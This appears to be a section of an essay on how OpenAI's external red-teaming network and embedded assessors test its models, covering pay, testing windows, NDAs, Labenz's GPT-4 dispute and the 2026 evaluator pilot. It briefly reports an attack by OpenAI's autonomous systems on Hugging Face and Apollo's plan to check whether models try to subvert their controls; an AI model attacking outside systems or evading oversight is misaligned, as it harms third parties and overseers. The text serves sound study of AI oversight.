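In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it offers to pay all its third-party assessors and that the payment never depends on their results. It pays Network members for their time, so their pay doesn't depend on their results either, though the worry about being invited back remains. Some assessors turn the money down. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. METR has donors to cover its salaries. Without pay, the Network would probably lose many of the people OpenAI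 most wanted to recruit, such as a paediatrician who tests models at the weekend and has no donors.

### Which version testers see, and for how long

OpenAI decides how long testers have with a model and which version they test. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Former employees also complained that OpenAI often tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, and then released a different one. Findings about the checkpoint may not hold for the released model.

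OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it added that outside assessors of o3 had received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. This partly answers the second complaint. The reply about automation is less convincing for Network members' work, because people need time to notice problems that nobody had thought to test for.

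Even a long test of the final version misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to trouble. The article's main example is an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so neither a test of the final version nor a Network member with a chat window and a list of instructions could have caught it. Apollo was hoping to become an evaluator with inside access when it made this argument, but its point about timing still holds.

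### What is in scope, and who judges the findings

OpenAI's staff decide which risks a campaign covers, so even a member who does excellent work can miss risks the staff left out. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who tested GPT-4, raised a broader problem in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*. He said red teamers mostly try to protect the system itself, but GPT-4 could also damage public institutions and people's trust in one another. He wanted developers to give early access to people building defences for those institutions, an approach he called "violet teaming". A campaign that consists of writing prompts and grading answers does little to help build such defences.

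*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed past red-teaming exercises and found that they differed widely in their aims, methods and reporting. It warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. This criticism applies less to the GPT-4o campaign than to a bare announcement that experts have red teamed a model, because OpenAI described the campaign's phases, the number of testers and a specific fix. But OpenAI decides how much to publish, and it did not give the number of testers for GPT-6 Astra.

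OpenAI also judges the findings. When Network members tested ChatGPT agent, most of their submissions fell below the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether those submissions were harmless or the thresholds were too high. Someone has to apply a common standard to reports from many specialists, and OpenAI's staff know the product best. But OpenAI's researchers agree with the critics, at least in principle, that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside, as Ahmad and colleagues wrote in the company's own white paper.

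### What testers may publish

In its 2023 call, OpenAI warned applicants that projects often involve an NDA or stay confidential indefinitely. It does not seem to have published the Network's agreement. The closest available evidence is a set of excerpts, released by OpenAI in November 2025, from its contracts with third-party assessors. It is reasonable to infer that Network members work under similar terms, because they may see the same unreleased models and an individual has less bargaining power than an organisation.

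The first excerpt allows assessors to use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they must submit it to OpenAI and get written approval before they publish or disclose anything. The second defines confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract.

The rule on unreleased models covers any version or snapshot that the public does not have when the tester wants to publish, along with everything that version produced. If a tester gets an alarming answer from an early snapshot and OpenAI then releases a safer version, the tester could still need permission to discuss the answer, because the public never received the snapshot that gave it.

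Under another, more generous excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the public version. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so it is unclear which terms a given tester would get.

OpenAI says that NDAs allow it to share confidential material, and that it reviews publications only for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The first point is persuasive, since no company would give testers a model without safeguards if they could post its answers online. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all been able to publish assessments after OpenAI's review. Still, a review for accuracy lets the company dispute a finding before anyone else has seen it. If OpenAI had ever refused an individual tester permission to publish, the NDA might well stop the tester from saying so.

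Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Cybersecurity researchers commonly give companies time for this too, but they often set a deadline so that a company cannot delay publication indefinitely.

Secrecy also harms other companies. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper by 34 authors on the obstacles facing independent researchers. Many do not report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal wording to protect researchers acting in good faith, and a centre that would pass reports to every company affected.

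A Network member has OpenAI's permission to attack the model, which should remove most of the legal risk. But the NDA probably makes it harder to tell other developers about flaws their models may share. A member who suspects that a flaw in OpenAI's model also affects Google's would have to rely on OpenAI to pass on the warning.

On 26 November 2024, artists with early access to the first version of Sora protested against similar controls by putting a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone use the model. OpenAI suspended access within about three hours. In an open letter, the artists wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as testers, red teamers and creative partners but was using them for unpaid work and publicity. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback. OpenAI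 pays Network members, so the complaint about unpaid work does not apply to them, but the objection to prior approval probably does, even if they volunteered.

### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

Nathan Labenz, co-founder of the video company Waymark, has given one of the most detailed accounts of a dispute between OpenAI and a tester. He tested GPT-4 in 2022, before the Network existed, and told the story in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. 80,000 Hours published the transcript.

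Labenz first tried GPT-4 as a customer. Its abilities astonished him, so he asked to join any safety review and dropped his other work for two months. The red team was small and not very active. Few of the others seemed to know how to get good results from a language model, and OpenAI's staff offered little guidance. For a while, Labenz wrote about half the posts in the testers' shared channel.

The early model would help with anything, however harmful. Labenz asked what standard of control it had to meet before release, and staff told him they could not share that. He asked whether they had a plan for the next, more powerful model, and they said they did but could not tell him anything about it. When OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse harmful requests, he found the safeguards very weak, and a staff member could not at first reproduce his results. He pressed them again about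 their plans, and they said the question was outside the scope of the programme.

Labenz warned the red teaming staff that he felt obliged to tell someone above them. He consulted a few well-connected friends, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board rather than go public. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and promised to look into his concerns. Soon afterwards, the staff called Labenz, told him it was inappropriate to have talked to other people, and removed him from the project. Another tester had reported him. The board member then told him he had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would stay internal.

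OpenAI had some reason to object, because Labenz had discussed an unreleased model with people outside the project. But he had gone to the staff first, and they had given him no approved way to raise a concern about the company's plans.

His opinion of OpenAI later improved. The company launched ChatGPT with the less capable GPT-3.5 and far better safeguards than the ones he had tested, and he came to think he had seen an early stage of a longer process. He urged OpenAI to tell its red teamers more, and staff replied that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently. His remaining complaint was that a failure he had reported in the proper format persisted through several updates of GPT-4, though he reported it again each time, and a later version fixed only the most blatant form.

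Labenz also had a reason to keep quiet apart from any contract. OpenAI featured his company, Waymark, on its website, and he did not want to harm a good business relationship. A Network member hoping for another campaign could feel the same pressure.

Other testers viewed the process more favorably. Murgia spoke to more than a dozen members of the GPT-4 red team, including Labenz, and many told her that OpenAI had carried out a rigorous safety assessment. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations and other security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer during testing. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was less satisfied and called for "much more robust safety evaluations" before AI systems gained the power of the internet.

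These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Labenz left after two months of an exercise that lasted about six, so he missed some of the improvement that others saw. He was also asking how OpenAI would decide that the model's answers were safe enough, which a tester might not learn from seeing them get safer.

### Can a tester stop a release?

OpenAI has given Network members no power to block a release. Its executives decide whether to release a model, subject to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any way for Network members to take a concern to the committee.

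Testing sometimes continues after launch. When OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, about three months after releasing the model, red teamers were still testing its developer API.

Outside testers can still affect what the public gets. For example, after SecureBio reported weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied an updated one. But this influence depends on the company agreeing with the finding. Ovadya thought it wasn't enough to trust companies to be responsible, so he suggested that a representative sample of the people affected by AI should help decide where to draw the lines.

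OpenAI has always described the Network as a complement to third-party audits, so criticising the Network for lacking an auditor's powers is a little unfair. But this defence depends on how good the audits are, and OpenAI's arrangements for them were in dispute in late 2026.

### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company's pilot, announced on 16 November, gives its four assessors much more access than a Network member is likely to get. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and talk to some of the researchers responsible.

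Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one group's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to it, whereas Labenz had to find a board member through friends.

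Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI has not announced a comparable right for network members. Those under an NDA would benefit from being able to say that OpenAI did not let them check something.

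Critics said the pilot fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, called the September promise an "overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak is hardly neutral, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators.

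OpenAI answered that the industry does not yet have standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce wrote that its access was not "employee-like", but it and OpenAI agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but insisted that it did not fulfil the pledge.

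The pilot is also short by the standard of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Transluce's first visit lasts six weeks, whereas GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that this mischaracterised the initial access and that talks were continuing. Nightingale judged the access too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. Apollo had already said that the original terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded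 evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).
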